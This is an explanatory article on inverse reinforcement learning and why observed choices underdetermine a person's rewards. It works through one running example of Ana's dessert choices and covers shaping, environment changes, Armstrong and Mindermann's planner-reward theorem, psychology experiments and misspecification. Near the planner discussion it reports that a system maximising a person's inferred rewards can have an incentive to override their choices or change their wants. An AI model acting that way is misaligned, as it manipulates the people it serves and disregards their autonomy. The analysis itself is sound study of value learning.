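Rewards can also depend on how an action turns out. Suppose cake makes Ana sluggish only half the time. Cake followed by a good morning earns 4 points and cake followed by a sluggish one earns 0, so the average is 2. It would also be 2 if both outcomes earned 2, or if they earned −96 and 100. Ana picks a dish before she knows how she will feel, so only the average affects her choice. Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves these averages $S'$-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. An outcome that never happens has no weight in the average, so its reward can be anything. The ambiguity disappears if the analyst assumes that Ana's rewards depend only on the state and the action.

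Finally, an optimal agent's choices don't determine the scale of its rewards, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Doubling would make a Boltzmann chooser more consistent, so an analyst can infer the scale from noisy choices, but only if they already know $\beta$.

### What each kind of data determines

Skalse and colleagues' results below cover different kinds of unlimited data, all from one environment. A trajectory is a record of states and actions, and a fragment is any stretch of one.

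| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The full set of optimal actions in every state | Potentials, redistribution, scale, and how much worse each rejected action is |
| Boltzmann choices, with $\beta$ known | Potentials and redistribution |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | Potentials that are equal at all starting states, and rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
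| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps, scale, and in some environments everything except the order of single-step rewards and where zero falls in it |

Optimal behaviour reveals the least about the size of rewards. An analyst can construct a compatible reward function by choosing any value for each state, giving the observed actions the rewards that produce those values, and giving every other action any lower reward. If Ana never eats cake, cake could be slightly worse than fruit or a million points worse. Observing only what she does reveals even less than knowing what she would do in every state. If she is always rested because she always eats fruit, the log has no evenings on which she is sluggish, so it doesn't show what she would choose then.

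Noisy choices are more informative than perfect ones because how often people choose an option depends on how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. Comparisons of fragments are even more informative because they can compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has a total reward of zero. The share of people who prefer the step then gives its reward directly. However, this is a strange comparison to ask a labeller to make, because it means judging whether an evening with fruit is better than no evening at all.

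Error-free comparisons reveal only an order of preference, as Ana's nightly choices among fruit, yoghurt and cake did. An order is not enough to choose between gambles, so error-free comparisons of fragments are not always enough to find the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. The other kinds of data in the table are enough, as long as the environment stays the same.

People reveal more by making errors only because the analyst knows the exact formula for the errors. Skalse and colleagues warn that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on this formula. With some other kinds of noise, choice frequencies would not reveal the size of the rewards.

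The ranking of feedback types also changes when data are scarce. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of feedback in a small simulated environment: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections of a robot's path, and emergency stops. Demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions when there were only five pieces of feedback, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. One demonstration implies that each action in it was at least as good as every alternative, while one comparison gives a single inequality. But comparisons can eventually cover any two trajectories, including ones no sensible person would follow.

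### When the environment changes

Suppose a shop starts selling a cake that tastes the same but doesn't make Ana sluggish. With her original rewards, when she is rested, the new cake earns 3 points and fruit earns 2. Both leave her rested, so the Boltzmann formula predicts that she chooses the cake 73% of the time. With the shaped rewards, the new cake earns 1.2 and fruit still earns 2, which lowers the prediction to 31%. Other potentials could give any prediction between 0 and 100%, so her old log, however long, is no evidence about whether she will choose the new cake.

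Potential shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment only if there is a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state. The reward for eating cake while rested and then waking up rested is still 3 after shaping, because the potential is 0 before and after. But this transition never occurred in the old environment, and an analyst who keeps one number per dish and state will use 1.2 for it instead.

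Much smaller changes in the environment can cause trouble if rewards depend on outcomes. Suppose cake used to make Ana sluggish 50% of the time and now does so 60% of the time. Add 500 points to cake followed by a sluggish morning and subtract 500 from cake followed by a good one. Cake's average reward in the old environment stays the same, so no choice Ana made there could reveal the difference. Its average in the new environment rises by $0.6 \times 500 - 0.4 \times 500 = 100$. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward function, there is another that is indistinguishable from it in the old environment but gives any average rewards we choose to the actions whose consequences have changed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that data with this ambiguity cannot guarantee transfer to a different environment.

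The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that at least one compatible reward function is misleading, but a program that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to select one with 500-point bonuses for feeling ill. In the new cake example, though, the misleading rewards are 1.2 and 2, which look simpler than the true ones.

### Observing several environments

The most direct remedy is to watch the same person in different circumstances. Suppose the analyst sees Ana, while rested, choose the new cake over fruit 73% of the time. Tomorrow is the same either way, so the cake's reward tonight must be 1 higher than the fruit's. In the old log, the difference including tomorrow was −0.8, so the remaining −1.8 comes from tomorrow. Dividing that by the discount factor of 0.9 gives −2, which means being sluggish is worth 2 points less to her than being rested. Together, the two logs determine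 all her rewards up to a constant.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives general conditions under which observed choices identify a reward function. In its setting, one expert in one environment is not enough. Several experts who share a reward function but face different dynamics can be enough, as can one person whose surroundings change, provided the environments differ in the right ways. Rawat and Rust report a proof that the inferred reward transfers to new environments if the transition matrices are linearly independent, even if some of the reward stays unidentified. Linear independence here means, roughly, that no environment's table of transition probabilities is a weighted combination of the others.

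All this assumes that the reward function stays the same when the environment changes. If Ana likes the new cake more because it is new, or hasn't noticed that it leaves her rested, the subtraction gives the wrong answer.

Larian and colleagues' algorithm first picks environments that rule out different reward functions, then picks feedback within them that takes little effort to give. In their experiments, rewards learned this way led to better behaviour in new environments than rewards learned from the same amount of feedback spread evenly. But the method is for a teacher who knows the target reward and wants to convey it, and an analyst trying to discover what Ana wants has a harder task.

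Other people can be part of the environment too. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds, such as a ranger and a poacher. Suppose the ranger spends half her days in the north of a park. A poacher who gets 4 points there when she is away and 0 when she is present averages 2. A second poacher doesn't care about rangers and gets 2 points either way. The two behave identically while she keeps this schedule, but differently once she moves north for good. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, watching the follower respond to one fixed strategy, for however long, cannot guarantee a good strategy for the leader.

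In their solution, the leader varies her strategy to learn more about the follower. The loss from acting on the learned reward is then roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of interactions, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by much in the worst case. The guarantee assumes that the follower chooses by the Boltzmann formula and that his reward is a weighted sum of features the leader knows.

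### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by setting the reward of one reference action in every state. In John Rust's study of bus engines, the reference action was replacing the engine, and its cost was part of the model. Kang goes through Magnac and Thesmar's proof that this is enough. The logarithms of the choice probabilities give the difference in $Q$ between each action and the reference action. If the reference action $a_s$ has a reward of 0, the value of each state must satisfy

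$$V(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a_s] - \log \pi(a_s \mid s),$$

which has exactly one solution. With $V$ known, the analyst can calculate every $Q$, and subtracting the discounted value of what follows leaves the reward.

For Ana, let fruit be the reference action. She chooses it 69% of the time in both states and it always leads to being rested, so $V = -\ln(0.69)/0.1 \approx 3.7$ in both states, and the reward for cake is −0.8 in both. These values describe the Ana who prefers fruit and doesn't mind being sluggish, and the prediction for the new cake is again 31%.

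Kang calls the assumption a normalisation and says it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is correct for predicting choices in the same environment, where every potential gives the same predictions. But setting fruit's reward to 0 in both states also implies that an evening with fruit is equally good whether Ana is rested or sluggish, which is false in the example. The analyst would have got the right answer by entering fruit's true rewards, 2 and 0. The method therefore works well when the reference reward is a known price, as with the engine, and is much riskier when someone sets it to zero for convenience.

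Adversarial IRL, which Lee and colleagues applied to serialised fiction, instead learns one function for the reward and a second for the potential. Kang shows that this split is reliable only under four conditions: the reward depends on the state alone; an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome; the states are suitably connected and the data cover them; and training reaches an exact equilibrium. If any condition fails, the ambiguity returns. The first would require Ana to care only about how she feels, not about what she eats.

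Researchers can also use a mathematical rule to pick one compatible reward function. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares, while *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* looks for rewards that are sparse, with few non-zero entries, or have a simple matrix structure. Such rules make clear what a program is estimating, but they recover Ana's actual rewards only if those happen to have the chosen form.

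### Choosing for a whole set of rewards

An analyst can also accept the ambiguity and keep every reward function compatible with the data. These functions form the feasible set. New data can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it, because every function in it must be compatible with all the data.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those compatible with the data and treat it as the true one. They also object that the test proposed by Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or a no. Two compatible reward functions may recommend slightly different actions, and it is useful to know how bad a mistake would be. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the compatible reward functions.

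Suppose the analyst has narrowed Ana's rewards to the two versions above, and an assistant has to decide how often to serve the new cake while she is rested. Cake is 1 point better than fruit under one version and 0.8 points worse under the other. Always serving cake risks losing 0.8 points an evening, and always serving fruit risks losing 1. Serving cake on five evenings out of nine loses an average of 0.44 points an evening under either version, which is the lowest worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If it is too high, the analyst needs more data before acting.

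The guarantee depends on a limit on how large rewards can be. Ana's old log is compatible with any difference in reward between the new cake and fruit, so without a limit the worst-case loss is infinite. Lazzati and Metelli assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Bayesian IRL also needs an assumption here, its prior, because more data never changes the relative odds of reward functions that predict the same choices.

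Feasible sets can also combine data from people who don't choose optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far their total reward falls short of the best possible. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. A new demonstrator is sure to shrink this set if their limit is tight enough and their behavior differs enough from what earlier demonstrators did. With enough variety, the method can recover the reward functions that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy.

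A reward function that gives every action the same number always stays in the set, because nobody can fall short under it, so Kim and colleagues still need extra criteria to choose a useful one. The analyst also has to assume limits on how far people fall short. If the analyst assumes that Ana falls at most a little short of her best possible evenings when she actually falls far short, the method can discard her true reward function, and nothing in her log would correct the limit.

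## Separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make

Suppose Ana now chooses cake over fruit every evening, whether she is rested or sluggish. Her friends think she wants to be healthy but can't resist the cake. She may instead like cake more than she minds feeling sluggish, and be doing exactly what she wants. The methods described so far can't tell which is true, because they start from a formula that turns rewards into choices, and that formula already assumes how often people fail to choose what they want. Nobody knows Ana's formula, so the analyst has to infer both it and her rewards from the same behaviour.

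*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves, in a short theorem, that no amount of observation alone can separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make. The paper also argues that preferring simple explanations, which resolves many similar difficulties in science, doesn't help here. That argument is partly theorem and partly conjecture, and the conjecture is open to a serious objection.

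### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner $p$ is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A perfect planner returns the best policy for any reward function. Ana's planner might return a policy that matches the best one except when there is cake in the fridge. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

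The observer in this setting knows the environment and the person's whole policy $\pi$, including what she would do in situations that never come up, so further watching would teach them nothing. Yet the policy is compatible with every reward function. To prove this, take any reward function $R$ and let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever rewards it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

This proof is almost a trick, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call it trivial, but the ambiguity it reveals is worse than potential shaping. Watching Ana choose between fruit and the new cake was enough to tell her real rewards from the shaped ones. It wouldn't help here, because one can always define a planner that ignores rewards and matches her behaviour with the new cake too. The same point holds in terms of probability. The likelihood of her policy under a given reward function is

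$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p),$$

which has no value until someone says how probable each planner is. An analyst who uses the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ has put all the probability on one planner.

Most conceivable planners are absurd, but some of the absurd ones are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs of this kind, which they call degenerate. For Ana, they look like this, with her friends' view added as the last row:

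| Reading | Planner | Reward | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | None, because she wants nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the dish with the highest immediate reward | 1 for cake, 0 for fruit | None |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the dish with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for cake, 0 for fruit | Every evening |
| Tempted | Takes the dish with the highest reward, but takes cake whenever it is within reach | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake, because she cares about her health | Every evening with cake in the house |

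All four readings predict cake every night. An assistant that wanted to help Ana would serve cake under the greedy reading, fruit under the tempted or anti-greedy reading, and either one under the indifferent reading. The anti-greedy reading also applies to the rest of Ana's life, giving −1 to everything she does and 0 to everything she doesn't do. If she looks both ways before crossing the road, an assistant that accepted this reading would conclude that she would rather not look.

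The cost of guessing wrong can be large. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy, $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R$, where $V^{\pi}_R$ is the expected total reward from following $\pi$ and $V^*_R$ is the highest total any policy can achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with corrupted reward signals. For every policy $\pi$ that an assistant might follow,

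$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Comparing a reward function with its negative gives a lower bound on the assistant's worst-case loss. Let $R$ be the reward function with the widest gap in value between its best and worst policies, and call that gap $M$. Under $R$, the assistant's loss is the best policy's value minus the value of the assistant's policy. Under $-R$, the best and worst policies change places, so the loss is the value of the assistant's policy minus the worst policy's value, both measured under $R$. The two losses add up to $M$, so at least one of them must be $M/2$ or more.

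Suppose the assistant serves Ana's dessert and knows only that each of the two dishes is worth between −1 and 1 to her. If it always serves the same dish, it could lose 2 points an evening, because that dish might be worth −1 and the other 1. If it serves each dish half the time, it loses at most 1 point an evening on average, and no other plan guarantees a smaller loss. Watching Ana doesn't improve this guarantee, because her behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

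### Preferring the simplest explanation

Results like this are common. For example, every past sunrise is compatible with the theory that the sun won't rise tomorrow, but scientists dismiss that theory because it needs an extra, unexplained exception. We might hope to dismiss the absurd planners in the same way, as needlessly complex. The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a thing.

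The degenerate pairs do very well by this measure. Running the planner on the rewards in any compatible pair produces Ana's policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes only a few more lines of code. The indifferent planner is the policy with an input that it never uses. In the greedy pair, the reward function returns 1 if an action is the one in the policy and 0 otherwise, and the planner is a loop that finds the action with the largest reward. If the shortest program for Ana's policy had a million characters and these additions took a hundred, the tempted reading could be at most about a hundred characters shorter than the degenerate ones.

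The formal version is a theorem that applies only to what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable programming languages. A language is reasonable, for a chosen constant $c$, if converting any compatible pair into a degenerate one adds at most $c$ to its length, and so does reversing the sign of both its parts. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are all at most $c$ longer than the simplest compatible pair. The proof takes only a few lines because the condition assumes most of what has to be shown, and whether a language meets it for a small enough $c$ is a matter of judgement. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the tempted reading of Ana and every other reading takes a million characters, so that simplicity favours her friends' view. No accepted definition excludes such languages, although ordinary ones, in which a short loop can find the largest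 number in a list, probably meet the condition.

This shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. The reading in which the person was tempted could still be simpler than all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, though they say their reasons are mostly qualitative. A sensible account of a person has to specify, for every situation, which biases appear and how large they are. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

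Separating what a person wants from their mistakes requires deciding what counts as irrational, and people disagree about that. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about gambles in 1974, participants gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any such separation reflects the person who made it, including their culture and how they were asked. Finally, they argue that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method and haven't found one.

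None of this quite establishes the conjecture. Something very complicated can still be part of the shortest description of something else. If the shortest program for Ana's behaviour first works out what she wants and then how she fails to get it, the tempted reading is the simplest, and the degenerate ones are slightly longer because they add a few lines to that program. The same argument also seems to imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics, which few people would accept. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, but one could instead propose an empty starting universe and a single law that everything happens exactly as it did. That theory is hardly longer than the shortest description of events, the true laws may be complicated, and physicists haven't found them all.

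*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a short post by Armstrong, offers a more direct defence, arguing that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does, even if we know their whole policy. For example, the tempted reading lets us calculate how far Ana falls short of what she wants on any given evening, which her policy alone does not. But this makes the tempted reading longer only if no short program can calculate the shortfalls from the policy. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence, though not proof, that none exists.

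The comparison with physics also has an important limit. Physicists can set up an experiment with new starting conditions and check whether the same laws hold, but nobody can give Ana a new reward function and see what behavior her planner produces.

Simplicity is even less help in finding the sign of the rewards. Any pair has a mirror image, in which both the rewards and the planner's treatment of them change sign. In the mirror image of the tempted reading, Ana wants bad health, mistakenly aims for good health, and fails because of the cake. In a reasonable language, this is about as simple as the original, since "find the largest" becomes "find the smallest" and plus becomes minus. A small difference in length could still strongly favour one of them, because if each extra bit halves a theory's probability, a lead of twenty bits means odds of about a million to one. But the lead would come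 from a quirk of the language, and there is no reason for that quirk to favour the right sign.

The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry. Ana's earlier log, with cake on 73% of evenings, fits a utility difference of 1.0 with $\beta = 1$ and a difference of −1.0 with $\beta = -1$ equally well. Analysts always take $\beta$ to be positive because they assume people tend to choose what they want.

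Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length penalizes the greedy pair, because its reward function runs Ana's whole policy again for every action it checks. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair takes no longer to run than the policy, and that a small change to the code removes most of the delay for the other two. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair, whose planner is a simple loop, and limiting only the rewards' complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that treats Ana as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

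### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs normative assumptions about what a person values or what counts as a mistake, because nobody can deduce these from observation. They connect this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be. A normative assumption can be modest, such as the rule that Ana's calm choices are better evidence of what she wants than those she makes with cake in front of her.

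Assuming that people want something, usually pursue it and sometimes make mistakes is enough to rule out the three degenerate pairs. But readings nearly identical to those pairs survive. In one, everything Ana does in her life is exactly what she wants, except for eating one slice of cake in March, which was a mistake. Each further assumption removes some of these readings, but an analyst who adds enough assumptions to leave only the sensible ones has more or less specified by hand which readings count as sensible.

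Only an assistant that acts for Ana needs to separate what she wants from her mistakes, as with the fruit at the front of the fridge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described treating things as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong distinguishes this from attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy them.

Asking Ana what she wants is not enough to separate her values from her mistakes, because her policy already includes what she says. If she would answer "I wish I'd had the fruit", the greedy reading assigns a reward of 1 to saying so, just as it does to eating the cake. To treat her answer as evidence about her values, the analyst has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants, which is often a good assumption but still a normative one.

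A more ambitious suggestion is to give up on planners and rewards. People don't have a reward function that they pursue with some degree of skill, so we shouldn't expect a best way to fit one to them. A program could instead learn to predict human behaviour without dividing it into a planner and a reward. People could then label examples of someone wanting a walk, or wanting her friends to accept her. New employees learn what their colleagues mean by a machine "acting up" in much the same way. With enough examples, the program would form a general concept of wanting that is useful even though its boundaries are vague.

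This could well work, and it avoids the theorem, which is about what one can infer from behaviour without labels. The normative assumptions are in the labels, because someone has to decide whether Ana's slice of cake goes under "wanted it" or "gave in", and the program learns whichever answer they give. Nearly everyone would label the clear cases the same way, but Ana's case is vague, and more examples of people going for walks won't settle it.

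One could also examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens, and Bob has been betting as if he has them. She calls. If she wants money, she has worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she has judged from his confidence that he does. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites, but she takes the same action. If Alice were a program, we could tell which reward she has by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half.

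Internal structure can distinguish people who behave identically, but it still needs interpreting. Interpreting the code depends on a variable with a name like "probability of winning" actually representing that probability, and neurons have no such labels. In the discussion below *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes looking for the mental models in which a person marks some outcomes as better than others, and he says that treating these marks as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. A reader adds that if I imagine what you want, my brain contains your marks as well as mine, so a scanner would need some way to tell them apart. Brain structure is therefore better evidence than behavior alone, but an analyst would still have to decide which parts of it count as values.

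One way to avoid relying on anyone's judgement is to define a person's mistakes as departures from what worked when humans evolved, but this replaces one normative assumption with another, which most people would reject. The proposal draws on the view that many biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory in the conditions where humans evolved. Ana's weakness for cake, for example, would have served her ancestors well when sugar was scarce. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the definition is extremely difficult to apply in practice. They add that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly what evolution selects for, and so would count a couple's use of contraception as a mistake.

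Researchers also make assumptions of this kind when they build particular biases into the planner, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman do with false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue the near future.

An advert can make people buy something, and a naive system would conclude from the purchases that they like it. A model with planners and rewards can instead describe the advert as putting people in a situation where their behaviour serves their real rewards badly, which is how Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person's reward function. They also show that a system that maximises a person's inferred rewards will often have an incentive to override their choices. Even if it has correctly worked out that Ana wants to be healthy and is bad at it, it can raise her total reward by making the decision for her, or by changing her until she never wants cake again. The model leaves out her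 interest in running her own life, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge.

### How people read each other

People routinely judge what others want and which of their choices are mistakes, without finding this impossible. They must be making assumptions to do so, and psychologists have some evidence of what those assumptions are.

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people infer others' preferences by assuming a model of how they choose and working backwards from their choices. In the experiment, 85 students ranked 47 cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one candy, X. Each card showed the bags of candy someone had to choose from and the bag they took, which always contained X. Taking X alone over a bag of four other candies is strong evidence of a liking for X, but taking a bag with X and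 three other candies over a bag with only one candy is very weak evidence, since almost anyone would do it.

The researchers compared these rankings with a model that adds up the utilities of the candies in each bag, assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann formula, and uses Bayes's rule to infer how much they like X. The rank correlation between the model and the average student was 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Half the students had cards about electric shocks instead of candy, and ranked them by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. For the shock cards, the correlation was 0.90.

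A rival theory is that people use rules of thumb, such as counting the options someone turned down. Jern and colleagues wrote down ten of these rules and fitted their weights to part of the data. On the remaining cards, the rules reached average correlations of 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, while the choice model, with no fitting, again reached 0.98 and 0.90. A version of the rules that guards against overfitting came much closer for shocks, at 0.88. Individual results also weaken the case for the choice model on shocks, because a single rule of thumb matched the rankings of 21 of the 39 remaining students better than the model did. People seem to work backwards from choices fairly reliably when the options are pleasant, and less uniformly when they aren't.

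A second experiment, with 160 people online, included a case that an older theory based on such rules didn't resolve. Lee takes a bag with X and one other candy and turns down two other bags of two candies each. Rachel takes X alone and turns down two single candies. Lee gave up more, which suggests he likes X, but he may have wanted the other candy in his bag. The choice model predicts a slightly stronger liking for X in Rachel, and on average the participants judged the same way. In a third experiment, people did not expect others to choose the best option every time, so they assume a planner that makes errors.

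This way of reading others seems to start early. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* describes research which found that children recognise by about 18 months that someone else can like different things than they do. *The Child as Econometrician* accounts for several experiments on young children with a model in which the child assumes that people pick whatever they like most.

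The choosers on Jern and colleagues' cards were hypothetical, so the students' inferences about their preferences could not be right or wrong. The experiment instead measured what the students assumed about how people choose. The choices on every card would make equal sense if the choosers had the opposite preferences and reliably picked what they liked least, but the students' average ranking was nothing like the one this explanation implies. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* calls the students' shared assumption the principle of rational action, meaning that people usually do what they expect will get them what they want.

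Armstrong is cautiously optimistic about learning values, which *Figuring out what Alice wants* calls "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People mostly agree about when someone is angry and whether drink impairs judgement, so an AI system could use the assumptions people already make about each other, and nobody would have to derive them from first principles. His later proposal for constructing a person's utility function starts from this idea. In the post on the information argument, he suggests that if a system already understands human concepts, it might be enough to tell it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. When a reader asked if he could extract the right assumptions from such a collection himself, he said no, but he expected this approach to get closer than others.

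A reader of the Alice post objects that extracting these assumptions is no easier than extracting values. A person's rules for judging what others want are mixed up in the brain with errors in applying them, the reader argues, so separating the two is the original problem again. For example, someone might judge that a friend wants one thing now and something else after an hour's thought. Armstrong concedes that it isn't easier, but says that once a system has these rules it can apply them to anyone, whereas learning one person's values doesn't help it learn the next person's.

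This optimism is also in tension with the argument for the complexity conjecture, which relies on people disagreeing about what is rational. Both can be true if people agree in broad terms and differ in detail. Nearly everyone would reject the idea that Ana hates cake and eats it every night out of perversity. But nobody in the candy experiments had to decide whether a choice was a lapse. Ana's friends could share every assumption the students made and still disagree about whether eating the cake is a weakness or a pleasure.

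### Which choices count

Economists face the same difficulty when they ask which policies would make people better off. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid it by treating choices themselves as a guide to welfare, rather than as evidence of some further goal.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion counts one option as better than another, roughly, if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If Ana always chooses cake over fruit, cake is better for her. If she chooses cake on the day but fruit when she orders the day before, the criterion doesn't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, even when the choices behind them do. Any finite menu therefore has at least one option that no other option beats, and an adviser can use the criterion without first explaining why the person is inconsistent.

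An adviser still has to decide what the options are. If every detail of a situation is part of the option, each option is available only once and the adviser can learn nothing from past choices. But some details have to count, and whether Ana is inconsistent depends on which ones. She isn't if "cake chosen on the day" and "cake chosen the day before" are different options. To decide which details count, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if another person picks it, so colour is part of the option. The timing of Ana's choice is not, because if someone else decides, she is no longer choosing at that time. Bernheim and Rangel call features like timing ancillary conditions, which may affect what people choose but which the adviser shouldn't count as part of what people get. They accept that other economists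 may draw the line elsewhere.

The adviser must also decide which choices to count. Some would ignore what Ana picks on the day, because temptation distorts it, and conclude that fruit is better for her. Others would ignore her advance orders, because people only appreciate a pleasure properly when it is close, and conclude the opposite. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". Their framework lets an adviser keep both sets of choices and accept that there is no answer. But they warn that counting every conceivable situation might produce so many contradictions that choices would be almost useless as a guide. They suggest leaving out some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate the chooser. Calling a situation manipulative is a judgement about when Ana's behaviour stops reflecting what is good for her, and Armstrong and Mindermann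 showed that this kind of assumption can't be derived from her behaviour.

Respect for choice is a substantive commitment as well. It appeals to anyone who distrusts officials who claim to know what people really want, and it limits how far an adviser can stray from what people do. It also means the adviser can never conclude that someone always chooses wrongly. If Ana orders cake in advance too, the criterion ranks cake above fruit even if she regrets every slice, because it counts only her choices.

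## Errors from a wrong model of how people choose

Analysts who have to build a working system can't wait for everyone to agree on which of Ana's choices are mistakes. They pick a choice model, usually the Boltzmann formula, and use it to fit rewards to her choices. Nobody thinks people choose exactly by that formula, so the model is always somewhat wrong, or misspecified. How much this distorts the inferred rewards depends more on the kind of mismatch than on its size.

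Suppose Ana now prefers fruit to cake by 1 point. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, she takes fruit on 73% of evenings, and an analyst who assumes the same formula recovers the 1 point. If she is tired and her real $\beta$ is only 0.5, an analyst who still assumes $\beta = 1$ correctly infers that she prefers fruit, but underestimates the difference as 0.5 points.

Now put the cake at the front of the fridge, and suppose this sways her as much as 2 extra points for cake would. She takes fruit on only 27% of evenings, and the analyst infers that she likes cake better by 1 point. In general, if $d$ is the true difference, $b$ is a constant push towards fruit (here −2) and $\hat\beta$ is the consistency the analyst assumes, the estimate settles at

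$$\hat d = \frac{\beta d + b}{\hat\beta}.$$

A wrong $\hat\beta$ rescales the inferred preference, but the push is added directly to it. More data makes the analyst more confident without correcting this error. After a million evenings of data, the 95% interval is less than 0.01 wide and still centered near −1.

The analyst could separate the two if the cake were sometimes at the back, where it gets no push. Ana would then take fruit on 73% of those evenings, and the gap between 27% and 73% would give the size of the push. But this works only if the analyst knows that position matters, records it, and assumes that Ana doesn't care about it for its own sake.

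### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches between the assumed and actual rules of choice are harmless when data are unlimited. In their set-up, one rule determines behaviour from the true reward function, while the analyst assumes another rule and finds a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under it. They use two standards to judge the inferred reward function. The lenient standard requires only that it have the same best policies as the true one, while the strict standard requires that it rank all policies in the same order.

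An analyst who assumes that people follow the Boltzmann formula will still meet the lenient standard if the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best one most often. Beyond that, the errors can follow almost any pattern. Ana could be careful when rested and nearly random when sluggish, and the analyst would still find her best policy. The condition fails in the example of the cake at the front of the fridge, because Ana's most frequent choice there is the wrong one.

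To meet the strict standard, the analyst can be wrong only about $\beta$, which scales all the rewards together. Similarly, an analyst who uses the maximum-entropy model can be wrong only about its consistency parameter. An analyst who assumes perfect rationality fails both standards if that model of how people choose is wrong in any way.

With any of these models, a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead can produce a reward function with the wrong best policy. In the earlier example, cake is 1 point better than fruit tonight, and being sluggish tomorrow is 2 points worse than being rested. Suppose Ana's real discount factor is 0.89, which makes fruit better overall by 0.78, but the analyst assumes 0.9. One reward function that fits her log under this assumption makes cake about 901 points better tonight and being sluggish 1,002 points worse tomorrow. These rewards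 put fruit 0.78 ahead at 0.9, which matches Ana's real preference. But at her real discount factor of 0.89, they put cake about 9 points ahead, so the best policy is cake every night.

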